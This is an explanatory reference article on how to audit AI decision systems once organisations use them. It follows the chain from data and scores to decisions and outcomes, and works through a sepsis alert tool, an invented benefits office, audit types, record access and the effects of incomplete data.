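# How to audit an AI system in use: following its decisions to their consequences

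## What is being audited when an AI system is in use

An audit of an AI system in use investigates what happens to people once an organisation relies on the system. Typically, the system uses the organisation's records about a person to predict how likely some event is, then passes the estimate to someone making a decision, such as a judge setting bail or a caseworker reviewing benefit claims. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these automated decision systems in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, and include both simple regressions and generative models.

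Developers test a predictive model before anyone uses it. They hold back part of the historical data, have the model predict the held-back cases, and compare its predictions with what happened. The resulting figure is useful, but it measures the model's performance on old data. A hospital that buys the model needs to know whether its patients will do better when the model is used.

The two can differ widely. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening condition, had a reported AUC above 0.80. AUC, the "area under the curve", is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When outside researchers checked the tool on thousands of hospital patients with sepsis, it missed 67% of them. It also raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised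 patients, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, and that many alerts leads to alert fatigue, where staff start ignoring them. The AUC doesn't show these problems because it summarises performance over every possible cut-off for raising an alert, and a ward uses only one.

Some of the gap comes from change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that incoming data drift over time, that users adapt to the system's output, and that the model is usually one part of a longer pipeline in which other parts can fail. Purchasing also contributes, because many public bodies cannot build their own models and buy one that a vendor developed for a different population, with accuracy figures that may not carry over.

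A more basic reason, which would hold even for a perfect model, is that a prediction has no effect by itself. Telling a doctor that a patient's risk is 80% helps the patient only if the doctor then does something different and it works.

### Four terms

The audit therefore covers more than the model. It covers a **sociotechnical system**: the model together with the people, rules, data, suppliers and affected persons whose interaction produces the results. The term comes from research on coal mining. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, by Chen and Metcalf, describes how researchers from the Tavistock Institute in Britain studied a mine shortly after the Second World War. New machinery there should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were eroding the gains. The miners had worked in small, stable teams and were paid by weight, and the machines had broken up the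 teams. Neither the machinery nor the workforce alone explained the disappointing output.

The designers of Sepsis Watch, a warning system at Duke University Hospital, planned around physicians' diagnostic skills, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of dealing with it. Chen and Metcalf credit both the model and the adaptations these staff made for the system's effectiveness.

In the narrow engineering sense, an **audit** is an independent check that software conforms to regulations, plans or specifications, according to a standard quoted in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it more widely, as any independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations for the purpose of accountability. Independent here means separate from the engineers who built the system, though the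 auditor may work for the same company. The audits discussed below are diagnostic, meaning they establish what a system in use does, to whom, and why. Checking the system against a rule fixed beforehand is a compliance audit, and advising on how to build it is design guidance.

An **outcome** is what actually happens to the person or matter a decision is about, which may differ from what the system predicted or the organisation recorded. For example, the outcome may be whether a patient had sepsis, regardless of the diagnosis on the chart.

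For the fourth term, this reference uses its own working definition. An organisation is **answerable to outcomes** when real results are recorded, reach someone able to change or stop the system, and lead to change. The 2020 paper describes accountability in the usual sense as being responsible or answerable for a system and its potential impacts. Being answerable to outcomes is a stricter test, because a company can accept responsibility in the usual sense without ever finding out what its system did.

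### The decision chain

Raji and colleagues gave a letter to each step between the data and the outcome in their 2026 framework. The example here is the sepsis alert.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| X | Data about the person | Patient history and electronic health record |
| R | Score | Estimated probability of sepsis |
| Ŷ | Flag | The "high-risk" label that pages a nurse |
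| D | Decision | Whether the patient gets early attention or a bed |
| Y | Outcome | Whether the patient develops sepsis |
| Z | Policy of using the tool | Whether staff see the alert, for which patients, and with what instructions |

The score is usually R(X) = E[Y | X], the average outcome expected among people with the same recorded data X. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is a probability. The system flags a person (Ŷ = 1) if R(X) is greater than a cut-off t, and does not flag them (Ŷ = 0) otherwise. Y is the outcome as measured, and the measurement may be poor, so an auditor has to keep asking what the recorded Y stands for.

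Ordinary accuracy testing covers X, R and Y and skips the middle. Each link can break separately.

A model can calculate a score correctly from data that is out of date. For example, if a claimant's file still lists a partner who moved out in the spring, the score will be based on the claimant's old household.

**From score to flag.** A system can score accurately and still raise false alarms if the threshold for a flag is set too low. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, describe a dispute over such a threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of the US Congress and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used the default 80% confidence threshold instead of the 99% it recommended for public safety work. For an audit of a system in use, the default is the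 better choice unless there is evidence that customers change it, because the flags that affect people come from the setting in use.

**From flag to decision.** People do not always act on an AI system's flags or scores. In one large pilot study that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that picked the most promising employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Judges follow risk scores inconsistently, which can bring back the biases that the scores were meant to remove.

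**From decision to outcome.** An umbrella keeps you dry, so someone deciding whether to carry one needs only a good forecast. But an extra hour with a guidance counsellor may not keep a pupil in school, even if the forecast of who will drop out is perfect. The evidence from education is mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system for schools suggested weak or null effects. The two programmes serve different students and offer different help, so the contrast cannot be used to judge either model, but it does show that predicting who is at risk is separate from helping them.

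**The policy around the chain**, Z, covers choices such as who sees the score, what they may do about it, and how hard it is to disagree. One US state law requires judges to heed the risk score or file a reason for departing from it, which gives the score more weight than it would have as optional reading. Z also covers other changes made at the same time as the system. If a doctors' surgery brings in an online form that ranks patients by urgency, and in the same month stops answering the phone after noon, any change in waiting times may have little to do with the form. In courts, too, new scoring tools often arrive alongside other reforms. Liu and colleagues warn that where jail populations fell after a tool came in, a change in prosecutors' practice may be part of the reason.

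The links also affect one another. A low cut-off produces many flags, which wear out the staff, and their decisions gradually return to what they were before the tool was introduced. Someone who studied only the model or only the staff would miss this. Yet the records of different links are seldom connected. Raji and colleagues note that New York City publishes a good deal about how well its pretrial risk assessment predicts, but not about how judges' release decisions change with the score.

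### Where the practice comes from

Auditing for discrimination predates algorithmic systems. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic organisations worked with researchers to document the state of race relations. There were not yet civil rights statutes to enforce, so the groups relied on information and persuasion. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which real people went through the process of looking for a home, and researchers compared how sellers and landlords treated them. The results influenced federal policy.

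Later researchers replaced the home-seekers with fictitious written applications. In the best-known study of this type, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, varied the signals of race, and found a large gap in callbacks. Using written applications made the experiments cheaper and better controlled, but also narrower, because a fictitious applicant cannot attend an interview. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 hiring experiments, only 13 of which went as far as the job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback. Most of the experiments measured callbacks, which were more convenient to measure than the job offers that mattered, and audits of algorithms have a similar problem.

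*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) began the move to algorithms by proposing that researchers test internet platforms from outside, as they had tested landlords. Its cautionary example was SABRE, a flight-booking system owned by American Airlines and used by travel agents across the country. Agents tended to pick the first flight on the list, and the airline arranged for that flight to be its own. The airline's president told Congress that preferential display was the reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators required booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria. Housing audits had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas a platform audit would single out one company. Auditors now often test platforms with "sock puppets", programs that pose as users and differ only in the trait under test.

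Outside auditors usually see only a system's outputs, since companies guard training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Their audits also tend to come after the system has already hurt people. In response, Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed a framework in 2020 for internal audits, in which a dedicated team of employees examines a product throughout its development and can recommend dropping it. They borrowed from aerospace and medical devices, where engineers document each design step so that others can check it. Internal auditors gain access but are less independent of the company, and an audit that finishes before launch can't include what happens once the system is in use.

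Audits of whole systems came most recently, after critics had named the "framing trap", in which researchers examine a model for fairness but leave out the people and institutions that turn its output into a decision. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) avoids this trap by following candidates through seven stages of a public employment agency's hiring process in Barcelona.

Such work and the tools for it are still rare. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers, and sorted them by the part of the system each one measures. The model accounts for 57.3% and the output for 42.6%, with some measures counted under both. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, report that only about 3% address the full system. Even that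 share overstates how common such work is, because most of the full-system measures concern sustainability, typically energy use. Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of a single component to a harm that users experienced. Their database search ended in August 2023, so newer measures may have narrowed these gaps somewhat.

Davis and colleagues studied audits rather than the measures covered in the earlier study. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that treat system integration, the way the parts work together, as central. They use aviation as a comparison. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an update to the control software went out without adequate review and pilots had not learned to counter its errors. Aviation normally guards against such failures with dedicated audits, which require an outside auditor,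 a traceable procedure under a recognised standard, and tests at the level where the fault would occur, including tests of the whole system for faults that arise there.

Most of the AI audits in the review fall short of this. About two-thirds of the documents propose a method rather than apply an existing one. Nearly three-quarters take an internal approach, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Some treat the model as if it were the whole system. One audit of "systems" that classify skin cancer measured only the models' sensitivity and similar properties. The search covered academic databases in late 2024 and will have missed work by companies and community groups, but the researchers were looking specifically for audits that reach beyond the model.

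### An invented benefits office

The calculations from here on use a made-up case. A benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and uses a bought-in model to look for overpayments. The model turns each claim file, X, into a score, R. The office flags the 500 highest-scoring claims as "high risk", and this flag is Ŷ. The decision, D, is whether to open an investigation, and the office's policy, Z, is to investigate every flagged claim. The outcome, Y, is what happens to the claimant and the money.

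In a typical month they investigate all 500 and record 300 as overpaid. The office divides 300 by 500 and reports a "60% hit rate".

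## Deciding what the audit has to establish

Suppose three people ask for an audit of the benefits office. A charity that advises claimants wants to know what the scoring has done to people, and why. The office's lawyer wants to know whether the scoring breaks a rule against discrimination. The manager who will negotiate the next contract wants to know how the system ought to work. They are asking for a diagnosis, a compliance check and design guidance, and the auditor needs different evidence for each.

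| | Diagnosis | Compliance | Design guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the office | What does the scoring do to claimants, and why? | Does the office meet a stated rule? | How should the office build and run the system? |
| Evidence | Case files, real outcomes, interviews, and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise | The text of the rule, and proof for each condition in it | Trials or experience of the proposed practice, its cost, and the office's aims |
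| Answer | A finding, and how sure the auditor is of it | Pass, fail or inconclusive | A recommendation |

Only the compliance question can end in a pass, and a pass means only that the auditor found enough evidence for every condition in the rule. One such rule is the four-fifths rule, which US employment regulators use. As *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes it, if one protected group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's, the gap is strong evidence of unlawful discrimination. Suppose the benefits office adopts this rule, and half of its 10,000 claims come from people born abroad. The model flags 400 of their 5,000 claims and 100 of the other 5,000. If the office counts "not flagged" as "selected", the selection rates are 92% and 98%. Dividing the first by the second gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.94, so the office passes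 easily even though claimants born abroad are four times as likely to face an investigation.

The pass is correct, but the charity would learn very little from it. Abebe and colleagues note that regulators meant the four-fifths rule to help diagnose discrimination, and that some employers now treat it as a target and overlook other kinds.

Sometimes there isn't enough data to tell whether a system passes or fails. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests for clinical decision tools before hospitals use them, with three possible verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. Each test compares a threshold with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values consistent with the data. Having few patients widens that interval, so a small hospital may get no clear answer. The paper also checks how far a tool relies on proxies for patients' group membership, but only as a diagnostic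 that doesn't affect the verdict, so a tool could pass despite a worrying result on that check.

### Checking against a criterion

The criterion need not be a law. In the internal audit framework that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020, it is the company's own list of AI principles. They illustrate the framework with two imaginary products, a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse. The audit has five stages:

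1. Scoping. The auditors review what the product is for, whom it could harm and which principles apply.
2. Mapping. They find out who is building the product, interview them, and start a list of possible failures and their effects. With the child-abuse tool, a false alarm may break up a family, and a missed case may end in a child's death.
3. Artifact collection. They gather the documents that the developers should have written, such as descriptions of the training data, and can demand any that are missing.
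4. Testing. They try to make the product fail, for instance with invented user profiles, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles and agree a plan with the engineers.

For the photo booth, the plan might be to retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off until a customer opts in. The child-abuse project might be cancelled. Raji and colleagues leave open how close to equal a model's performance across groups has to be. They suggest the field could develop tolerances like those in safety engineering. Until it does, two honest teams could apply the same principle of fairness to the same test results and disagree about whether to launch.

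*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives the auditor much less discretion. In its "criterion audit", someone first breaks a law or standard down into conditions that an auditor can verify, and an independent outsider then determines whether the system meets them. The auditor starts by learning how the system works. The company submits documents for each condition, and the auditor checks that they are true, perhaps by watching staff redo a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report with the result for each condition, and the system gets a certificate showing whether it passed. Risk assessments, by contrast, have open-ended results, such as a ranked list of dangers.

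Lam and colleagues develop a version of the audit in which the company tests its own model and the auditor judges the testing. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves are poorly placed to judge them impartially, but concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. At the benefits office, rubber-stamping seems the bigger danger, since the office chose the 60% figure and holds all the records behind it.

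A criterion audit also depends heavily on the wording of the rule. A rule that is too broad makes the audit ineffective, and one that is too narrow reduces it to a checklist. When Lam and colleagues wrote conditions for New York City's law on hiring tools, they added some on governance and risk assessment, which they consider prerequisites for a sound bias calculation. Another auditor could leave these out, and a company can choose the more lenient auditor. Financial auditors have four standard kinds of opinion, one of which is a formal refusal to give an opinion, with the reasons stated. AI auditors have no widely adopted equivalent, so one firm's pass may not mean the same as another's. Lam and colleagues disclose that they all work for a business that sells these audits, which makes what they admit about the industry's weaknesses more persuasive.

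An audit at the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca gives an idea of how much work is involved. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca had published five principles for its use of data and AI in November 2020, covering matters such as privacy, fairness and human oversight. In the last quarter of 2021, an outside firm examined how well the business followed them. The audit took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours, about a year's work for one full-time employee.

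For that, the company got a review of its procedures and of selected projects, based on interviews and documents, with no testing of models. "I don't see what this has to do with AI," one employee said. Mökander and Floridi defend the approach, arguing that it needs less access to confidential data and can improve systems the company has yet to build. But they say such an audit cannot establish the effects that AI systems have over time as they change.

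Even reviewing the procedures was difficult. Staff disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager insisted that the team did only large-scale analytics. The company had no full inventory of its systems, so the auditors relied on the business to pick projects for closer study. When they asked about the training data for one system, an employee said that only the external partner had it. The benefits office also bought its model from outside, so it could well give the same answer.

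The study is limited because AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate and the researchers did not measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved. They did see managers start discussing the principles with their teams because the auditors were coming. In a later thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Mökander warns that saying a system "has been audited" may give a false sense of security as long as people lack a shared understanding of what these audits involve.

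### Advice on building and running a system

The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a prominent example of design guidance, meant for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It groups the work under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Governing applies at every stage and across the organisation, while the other three can apply to a particular system. At the benefits office, mapping would include writing down what the scoring is for and whom it affects. Measuring would include estimating how often the scoring goes wrong, and managing would mean deciding what to do about those errors. Governing would include giving a named person the authority to act.

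NIST also lists the qualities to aim for, including validity, safety, security, transparency, privacy and the management of harmful bias. An office that follows this advice has better prospects than one that ignores it, but someone would still have to check whether its claimants are better off.

Guidance becomes an audit criterion once someone makes following it a requirement. If the office's next contract requires the vendor to follow the NIST framework, an auditor can conduct a compliance audit to check whether the vendor did so.

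### Writing a diagnostic question

A diagnostic audit has no ready-made criterion, so it can turn into a search for anything that looks bad. A good starting point is what the organisation says the system achieves. The auditor collects these claims from the contract, the website, staff training and interviews with managers, and writes them down in the organisation's own words.

People who work with the system, or are subject to it, will have concerns that appear in none of those documents. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) describe how to make such concerns measurable. They turn each concern into a construct, an explicitly defined property measured through observable signs, and record the assumptions and the missing evidence. Their example is an imaginary rail company that uses AI to rank job applicants, where managers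 worry that staff rely on the tool too much. The construct is "over-reliance", and the signs include how often staff depart from the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the AI's summary before the application. If nobody records these departures, the evaluator will have to watch staff at work. Holmes and colleagues have not yet applied the method in a real deployment, and they note that it depends on documents that organisations often don't keep up to date.

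The next step is to work out what the auditor should be able to see if a claim is true, and what would count against it. The decision chain helps, because it forces the auditor to say which link a claim is about. For the benefits office the list might begin like this:

| The office's claim | Link | What should be visible if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Six in ten people we investigate were overpaid" | Decision to outcome | Independent reviewers agree with nearly all the overpayment findings | Reviewers reject more than 10 findings in a random sample of 100 |
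| "The model finds overpayments that staff would miss" | Data to flag | Staff who pick 500 claims without the score find fewer real overpayments | They find as many |
| "Staff decide whom to investigate" | Flag to decision | Staff leave some flagged claims alone | They investigate every flagged claim |
| "The system saves public money" | Policy to outcome | The office recovers more than it would have without the system, after appeals and all costs | It recovers the same or less |

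The statement about staff proves false on the first day, because the office investigates all 500 flagged claims. Staff may still use judgement to decide whether a claimant owes money, but the model determines whom they investigate.

With a limit of 10 rejected findings, the office is unlikely to fail through bad luck, and a serious problem is unlikely to go undetected. The office records 3,600 overpayments a year, and the reviewers draw 100 of those files at random. If the office is wrong in only 5% of cases, there is about a 1% chance that the sample contains more than 10 errors. If it is wrong in 20%, the chance is over 99%. An error rate of 10% would exceed the limit about 42% of the time, so an auditor who thinks that 10% matters needs a larger sample.

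The auditor should write all this down, and date it, before opening the files. After the reviewers have rejected 14 findings, it is easy to think of reasons why 14 isn't many. The claim about saving money is especially easy to defend whatever the result. If the office recovers a lot, managers can say that the model is catching people, and if it recovers little, they can say that the model is deterring them. Deterrence is a reasonable hypothesis, but it should also have other effects, such as fewer errors in new claims after the office announces the scoring. If the managers commit to that prediction in advance, the auditor can check it.

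### From a finding to a recommendation

Suppose the reviewers reject 20 of the 100 findings. That suggests that about 60 of the 300 people the office records as overpaid in a typical month owed nothing. If the office made 20 such mistakes a month before it had the model, the auditor can report that more people are now wrongly judged overpaid. The office could respond by retraining the model, raising the threshold for a flag, improving appeals or withdrawing the system, and the auditor's result doesn't rule out any of these.

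*R-BED* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating AI systems, notes that the organisation adopting a system usually has to work out for itself how to turn test results into a decision. The method separates the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision about deployment. This separation is useful because it reveals the assumptions made after the test, although the paper acknowledges that parts of the method are untested.

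One such premise is how to weigh one harm against another. Here are invented monthly figures for three of the options, where a higher threshold means flagging 300 claims instead of 500:

| Option | Real overpayments found | People wrongly judged overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 240 | 60 |
| Raise the threshold | 175 | 25 |
| Withdraw the model | 120 | 20 |

Let w be the number of missed overpayments that would be as bad as one wrong judgement. The case files don't contain this value, so the office has to set it. Each option is then worth the overpayments it finds minus w times its wrong judgements. Raising the threshold misses 65 real overpayments and spares 35 people a wrong judgement, so it beats changing nothing if w is above 65/35, or about 1.9. Withdrawing the model misses another 55 and spares 5 more people, so it beats raising the threshold only if w is above 11. An office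 that sets w at 1 should change nothing, at 5 it should raise the threshold, and at 15 it should withdraw the model.

The argument also lacks evidence that the remedy would work and of what its drawbacks would be. Only the top row of the table comes from the audit. The figures for a higher threshold are a forecast, and those for withdrawal assume that the office would return to performing as it did before the system.

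Retraining makes sense only if the model is the source of the problem. If investigators treat a flag as proof of guilt, a new model may change little. The training data could also be a problem, because if the vendor retrains on the office's own records, a fifth of the "overpaid" examples will be people who owed nothing. In their 2026 framework, Raji and colleagues also cite recent work in which measures such as expanding access to a service did more for social welfare than improving predictions. An auditor shouldn't assume that improving the model is the best use of the money.

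If better appeals reversed 30 of the 60 wrong judgements and none of the right ones, the office would still find 240 real overpayments and leave 30 people wrongly judged. That would be better than every option in the table unless w is above 12. But this assumes that people who owe nothing will appeal, the panel will recognise them, and months of reduced payments will do no harm in the meantime. The office would also have to pay for the panel.

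The auditor can still make a recommendation, as long as it includes its conditions. For example, the office should raise the threshold if it considers one wrong judgement worse than two missed overpayments and a trial confirms the forecast for the higher threshold. Anyone who disagrees can then say which condition they reject.

### Two objections

This separation of facts from values comes too late to keep value judgements out of the audit, because the auditor already made one in choosing what to count. The benefits office looks only for people who receive too much. An auditor who counts wrong accusations adds one harm to what is measured, and one who also counts claimants who receive too little adds another.

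Organisations make such choices too, often without noticing. Abebe and colleagues cite tools that estimate the "risk" posed by someone awaiting trial. Judges are legally concerned with whether the person will flee or commit violence, but many tools predict something much broader, such as whether the person will miss a court date. People may miss a court date because they have no transport or get the time wrong. An auditor who accepts the tool's definition of risk will also exaggerate the danger.

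Homelessness services face a similar choice. Many American services rank people by how likely they are to become homeless again without extra help. Suppose housing support would cut one person's risk from 90% to 85% and another's from 50% to 20%. Ranking by risk puts the first person ahead, while ranking by benefit puts the second ahead. Raji and colleagues see reasons for either ranking, and ask organisations to discuss the choice openly instead of adopting whichever one comes with the tool they buy.

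So values settle only which outcomes the auditor looks for. The files show whether the office made 20 mistakes or 60, and a manager who cares only about public money can check the count as well as the charity can. Abebe and colleagues see an advantage in having to define things this precisely, because outsiders can challenge a written definition. The auditor can help by publishing the list of outcomes in advance, saying who chose them, and reporting each separately instead of combining them into one score. Readers can then decide how much weight to give each one. They can't weigh a harm that nobody thought to count, which is a strong reason to talk to claimants before the list is final.

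The other objection is that diagnosing a problem is of little use without a remedy. Abebe and colleagues take this seriously, noting that the scale of homelessness and mass incarceration is well known, but the will to deal with them is still lacking. The record of AI audits is also discouraging. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some audits led to results such as a redesign, a recall or a change in policy.

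Still, some audits have had large effects without proposing a fix. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that several commercial face-analysis products performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported that they had improved their products. Further research and campaigning followed, and governments began to question or restrict the use of face recognition. The campaigning probably mattered a good deal, so the case doesn't show that findings are enough by themselves, only that an auditor can be useful without knowing how to fix the problem.

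Acting without a diagnosis can also do harm. If the benefits office had responded to complaints by ordering a retrained model, it could have paid the vendor to train the model on the office's own past mistakes.

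## Getting access to records, people and data

To check the benefits office's claims, the auditor needs records from every link in the decision chain. Asking for them in the order of the chain makes it easier to notice a missing one. A first request might look like this:

| Record | What the auditor can test with it | The problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data, as they stood on the day of scoring | Whether the model worked from correct and current facts | An out-of-date file looks like a fault in the model |
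| Scores for every claim | Whether higher scores go with more overpayments | The auditor can't tell a near miss from a claim that scored zero |
| The threshold for a flag, and every change to it | Whether a rise in flags came from the claims or from the office | Results from before and after a change run together |
| Staff instructions and training material | Whether staff do what the office tells them to do | Bad instructions look like bad staff |
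| Override logs, with reasons | How often staff depart from the system, and whether they are right to | "Staff decide" remains an assertion |
| Appeals and their results | Which findings the office later reversed | Every recorded overpayment counts as real |
| Later outcomes, such as repayments, debts and new claims | What happened to the claimant and the money | The audit stops at the decision |
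| Contracts and budget papers | What the vendor promised, what it may keep secret, and what the system costs | Nobody can check the claim about saving money |

The request should cover all 10,000 claims a month, including the 9,500 that the office didn't flag. With only the flagged files, the auditor would see that 400 of the 500 came from people born abroad, but not that people born abroad made only half of all claims.

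The auditor also needs the data as it stood when the model scored each claim. Many databases overwrite an old address with the new one, so a file opened today may not contain what the model used in March. The lowest score that leads to an investigation changes from month to month, because the office flags the 500 highest scores. The auditor needs each month's cutoff and a record of any decision to flag more or fewer claims.

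The auditor will need to interview people to answer some questions. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system, such as logs of what it did, from records about it, such as manuals and risk assessments. If the manual requires caseworkers to read the whole file but the log shows them opening investigations within a minute, the caseworkers can explain why. The auditor should interview them without their managers present, and find claimants through the charity as well as the office, because the office might choose satisfied ones.

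### What organisations record

Many organisations already hold much of this information. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. 87% said their organisation automatically records information about its system, and 47% said staff record some of it by hand. The most common reasons for recording it were to monitor or improve performance (74%) and to check that the system works correctly or find faults (65%).

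Records made for those purposes may not contain what an auditor needs. Software can log that a caseworker closed a case, but someone usually has to type in the reason, so the reasons are likely to be the weakest part of an override log. Only 15% of respondents thought their organisation was failing to record something it should. This is weak evidence that records are complete, because the respondents were recruited online for their experience in software development, most had been in their roles for five years or less, and people rarely notice that a record is missing if nobody has asked them for it. Another 16% reported problems in the records they did have, such as missing details and inconsistencies.

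Twenty-three respondents also said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (performance targets) and undoing them after the audit. An auditor can check for such changes by asking for a backup made before the audit was announced and comparing it with the live data.

Documentation of how a model was built is often poor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers tend to see writing it as slow and optional. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, which include some social welfare systems. These requirements should help, but even a complete software log can leave out the caseworker's reasoning.

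An auditor can learn from public registers of AI systems before asking anyone for access. Canada's federal government published its first in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 systems in it. The entries come from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. They usually describe what a tool can do and who built it, though 24.4% don't specify what data it uses. They seldom explain how staff learn to use the tool, and many don't mention that it could be wrong.

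The border agency, for example, uses a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is advice or triggers a compulsory check. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used in processing visa and permit applications, isn't listed under that name. Federal policy also requires impact assessments for automated decision systems, but Das and colleagues cite an outside count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published assessment, though the policy may not cover all of those tools.

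Das and colleagues studied the text of the register, not the systems in use, so details missing from an entry may still exist in an agency's files. Those missing details give an auditor a good list of what to ask for. The register covers the data and scores in the decision chain better than the decisions, and it barely covers outcomes.

### How much access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and retrain it. Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access covers other information about the model, such as training data, source code, details of how it is used and the results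 of the company's own tests.

They argue against relying on outputs because queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, rule one out, since there are far too many possible inputs to test. The auditor also can't tell from outputs whether a bad result came from the model or from a filter placed after it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Access to the weights lets an auditor search for failures much more efficiently, and access to the training data lets them trace some failures to their source.

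Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get. They argue that an output is firm evidence because nobody can dispute that the system produced it. They add that the same test still works after the vendor rebuilds the model, and that the vendor doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. They accept that outputs can't show what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice, and that an auditor will often need more than black-box access. How much more is disputed, and Cen and Alur think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary.

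An auditor of a system in use usually needs access to documents and staff more than access to the model's weights. Casper and colleagues' arguments for white-box access mostly concern large neural networks, whereas a benefits score may come from a fairly simple formula. If the auditor could query the model, they could remove the departed partner from a claimant's file and see how far the score falls. But even with complete access to the model, they couldn't learn from it what investigators do with a flag.

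Companies object that auditors might leak their models, but Casper and colleagues point to several safeguards. Auditors can run tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model, or develop tests on a mock version and have the company run them on the real one. They can also work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements. Sensitivity alone is a weak reason to refuse access, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites.

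### What happens when the data are incomplete

Organisations often offer a compromise, such as group totals, a small sample or records with some details removed. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, tested how such compromises affect a measured racial gap. Using two real datasets, they trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and another to predict which of 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State had public health insurance. They set aside 30% of each dataset for a simulated audit and measured the gap before and after damaging the audit data in five ways. They repeated this over 100 random splits.

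They counted an estimate as reliable if it fell within the 95% confidence interval from the undamaged data. Both models had fairly small gaps, so the researchers also made versions with large gaps by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

| Change to the data | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to group totals | Seldom misleading, unless the noise was heavy or the sample small |
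| Smaller sample | After a 70% cut, 68% of estimates were reliable |
| Inputs removed before running the model | Unreliable after losing 2 to 3 minor inputs (insurance) or 5 to 7 (parole) |
| Values missing for the disadvantaged group only | With 1% missing, 72% of estimates were reliable |
| Synthetic records in place of real ones | Real gaps looked smaller, and where they were large under 1% of estimates were reliable |

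Losing minor inputs changed the estimates but usually not which group came off worse, while losing a major one could hide a large gap. Small samples were more likely to mislead when the gap was small. In the parole case, where the true gap was 7 percentage points, a quarter of the samples of 500 people showed the wrong group as worse off, as did over 10% of the samples of 1,000.

Synthetic data are computer-generated records that statistically resemble the real ones. The result for these records is the most worrying, because organisations can present them as a safe substitute. One generator, PrivBayes, made the groups look equal whether the true gap was small or large. An auditor who receives only synthetic records should not report that a system treats groups equally.

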